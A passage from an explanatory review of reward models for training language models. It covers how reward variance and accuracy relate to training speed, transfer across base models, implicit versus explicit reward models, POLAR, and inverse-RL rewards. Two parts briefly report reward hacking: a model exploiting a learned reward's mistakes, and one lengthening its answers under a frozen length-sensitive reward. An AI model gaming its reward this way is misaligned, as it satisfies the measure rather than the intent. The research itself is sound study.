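with the variance averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores. A weak push at the start could in principle grow quickly, but the proof shows that low variance prevents this too.

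Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong can improve it quickly if the reward model scores one very good answer much higher than the others.

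The variance also depends on which language model writes the answers. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and a reward model gives +1 to A and −1 to everything else. One language model writes A 20% of the time and almost never writes B, so its scores have a variance of 0.64. Another writes B 20% of the time and A once in 10,000 attempts, so its variance is about 0.0004, and the push towards A is 1,600 times weaker. A reward model that gave +1 only to B would work well for training the second model but badly for the first. The proof that different starting models need different reward models uses this construction.

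The theorems assume exact calculations and very small training steps, and those that compare reward models use the simplified model with one number per answer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise their variance, but it would also amplify the noise in the estimated training updates. In preliminary experiments, it didn't change the results.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its judgments, varying the share of comparisons that used answers from the language model they would later train. A sixth reward model used the true scores but shrank them by a factor of 1,000 for half the prompts, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using each reward model.

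The language model improved clearly more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones. For roughly the first pass through the data, a learned reward worked better than the true reward, which had a lower variance. This advantage disappeared with longer training because the language model began to exploit the learned reward's mistakes. Across the six reward models, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. In three similar experiments with a smaller language model, it was only 0.26 to 0.41, so variance alone is a weak predictor. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better in all four experiments.

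### Four reward models and six language models

Razin and colleagues also took four public reward models and used each to train six language models. The table shows the gain in true reward. The number after each reward model's name is its score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark. "Tuned" models were first trained on good example answers, and "Instruct" models are the developer's chat versions.

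| Language model | GRM-Llama-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B, tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3B, tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

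RM-Tulu-8B was the best teacher for the tuned Llama 1B and the worst for the Instruct version of the same model. The variances of the reward scores fit this reversal. RM-Tulu-8B's scores varied more than GRM-Llama-3B's on the tuned model's answers (0.600 against 0.562), but less on the Instruct model's answers (0.299 against 0.323).

The reversal is fragile, though. With another common training algorithm, RM-Tulu-8B lost its lead on the tuned model, and all four reward models were within the margin of error. GRM-Llama-3B had the highest average for four of the six language models, including the three largest, and for the smallest Pythia, the reward model with the lowest variance did as well as any. High variance did not help without accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced large gains in its own scores, but it picked the better of two answers only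 64–68% of the time, and the true reward rose less.

All 24 combinations of reward model and language model raised the true reward, even when the two models came from different companies. The failures were much milder than the theorem allows.

### Reward models built from a different base model

A larger test found a bigger disadvantage. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They then used 17 reward models to train one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with reinforcement learning. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions.

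Some of the reward models used Tulu or a later version of it as their base, and others used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are closely related because both were made from Llama 3.1 8B, though by different developers. The table also gives average scores when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from Tulu. These scores come from a slightly different set of tests, so they can be compared only with others in the same column.

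| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from Tulu, with unrelated training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built from Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

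The reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among Tulu's answers. But when used for training, they added only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while a Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of only 49.8 added 6.1. The correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.72, excluding three deliberately bad reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation among top reward models on the original RewardBench.

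Benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. In best-of-16, the reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the language model, so it only needs to rank those answers correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards new answers, so the reward model must also score those accurately and give them sufficiently different scores.

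Malik and colleagues don't establish why the base model matters so much. They ruled out their first setting of the KL penalty as the cause by trying a second. They also found that reward models slightly favour answers written by their own base model, which might make Tulu write more like Llama, but nobody tested whether this lowered the scores. They couldn't test less closely related models because using a reward model that splits text into tokens differently from the language model is complicated.

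One recommendation is to train a new reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one instead of reusing the finished network, which means the learned reward itself isn't transferred. Mismatches between a reward model's base model and the language model it is used to train are probably common, since *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models.

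### The same answer in other words

Two language models often give the same answer in different words, so a reward model used for both must base its score on an answer's meaning rather than its wording. How well it does this depends on how it computes the score.

The reward models described so far are explicit, meaning that they have an output layer for the score. A language model can also serve as an implicit reward model, without any new layer:

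r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the model after training on the comparisons, π₀ is the same model before that training, and β is a constant. An answer scores well if training made it more likely. Scoring answers this way is close to using the logarithm of a demonstrator's policy as the reward, which described the demonstrator's habits more than its goal.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models and the same comparisons. In a simple test, the good answers agreed with a statement and the bad ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still made no mistakes, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.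 The implicit models had therefore learned to prefer almost any new way of disagreeing.

An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. Raising the score of "Yes, I agree" therefore also raises the score of "Certainly". An implicit model raises the score of "Yes, I agree" by making those particular words more likely. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so this can make "Certainly" less likely and lower its score. In a puzzle about finding routes through a graph, implicit models recognised correct routes 99% of the time without ever producing one. This is evidence against some researchers' earlier suggestion that implicit models do worse because they must also learn to write good answers.

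In a more realistic experiment with six language models and everyday chat prompts, Razin, Lin and colleagues paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Explicit models lost some accuracy on these answers but usually ranked them more accurately than implicit models did. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well or better. Explicit models also left wider gaps between their scores, which should make training a language model with them faster, but the experiment did not test this by training a second language model.

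### The case for a general reward model

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best evidence that one reward model can serve many language models. Its method, POLAR, scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt. The network first trains on answers from a large and varied pool of language models, learning to give higher scores to pairs written by the same model. People then rank three answers to each prompt, and the network learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the best than the worst answer is. The network doesn't need a fixed standard because the reference answer defines what is good.

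The experimenters used POLAR and several ordinary reward models to train four language models from three families. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Language model | Before | InternLM2-Reward-7B | Skywork-Reward-8B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.49 | 57.82 | 57.92 | 60.49 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.36 | 48.06 | 49.22 | 49.64 | 56.33 |
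| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.95 | 54.95 | 57.04 | 58.83 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.49 | 64.29 | 66.08 | 67.15 | 70.47 |

POLAR's base model was an earlier InternLM, yet POLAR improved Llama the most, by 9 points. The ordinary reward models give mixed evidence on whether it helps to share a model family. InternLM2-Reward-7B improved its own family by 1.3 points, Llama by 0.7 and the Qwen models not at all. But Skywork-Reward-8B, which is based on Llama 3.1, improved the smaller Qwen slightly more than it improved Llama. A shared base model is therefore not always necessary, and the sharp drop that Malik and colleagues saw may be partly due to their particular models and training settings.

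Much of POLAR's advantage comes from its first stage. InternLM3 reached 60.76 with a 7B version that skipped that stage, and 59.73 with one that also lacked the reference answers. Learning from many writers plausibly helps for the same reason that learning from several robot bodies did, because no single writer's habits can explain all the data. The reference answers alone don't account for the gains, since ordinary fine-tuning on them left InternLM3 at 56.44.

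Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR needs a good reference answer for every training prompt. A developer who moves to new prompts can reuse the network but has to get new reference answers, which are part of the reward, from people or a stronger language model.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

A few researchers have applied IRL to language models, as in the *IR³* experiment described earlier. Before that, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from language models already trained with RLHF and used those rewards for further fine-tuning.

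Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a reward from example answers. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the examples in their main experiment, using one style for adults and another for children. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: helpfulness, harmlessness, length and five measures of topic. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the examples from the language model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is an example. As in adversarial IRL, PARED refits the classifier while the language model learns.

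The measure of success was how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 3B on the examples gave 79.0%, and PARED then raised this to 85.8%. The finished reward was also frozen before training in another test, to see whether it could be used to train a model without refitting.

| Length among the features | Starting point | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
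|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fine-tuned Qwen | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Yes | Original Qwen | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| No | Fine-tuned Qwen | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| No | Original Qwen | 83.2% | 84.6% |

When length was included as a feature, training on the frozen reward made the fine-tuned model much worse. The classifier had given longer answers a higher score, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Without length, the frozen reward worked almost as well as the refitted one. A designer can therefore get a reusable reward from this method by removing the features a language model can easily exploit, but the designer has to know which features those are.

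Moving such a reward to another language model adds a risk, because the classifier learns only how the examples differ from one model's answers. If Qwen's answers are already as harmless as the examples, harmlessness doesn't help the classifier tell them apart and may get no weight. A less harmless model trained on the same frozen reward would then get no extra reward for becoming more harmless.

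Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model family, using Gemma 3 4B and the same examples. PARED raised the fine-tuned Gemma from 50.1% to 61.8%, with the gain concentrated in answers for children. But they fitted a new reward to Gemma's answers, so the result shows that the method works on another model family and doesn't show that a learned reward carries over.

The same fixed reward, a plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, raised the fine-tuned Gemma from 50.1% to 75.9%, well above PARED, but lowered the fine-tuned Qwen from 79.0% to 73.8%. A larger Gemma model produced the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so the fine-tuned Gemma may have benefited from being in the same family, but it also had much more room to improve than Qwen.
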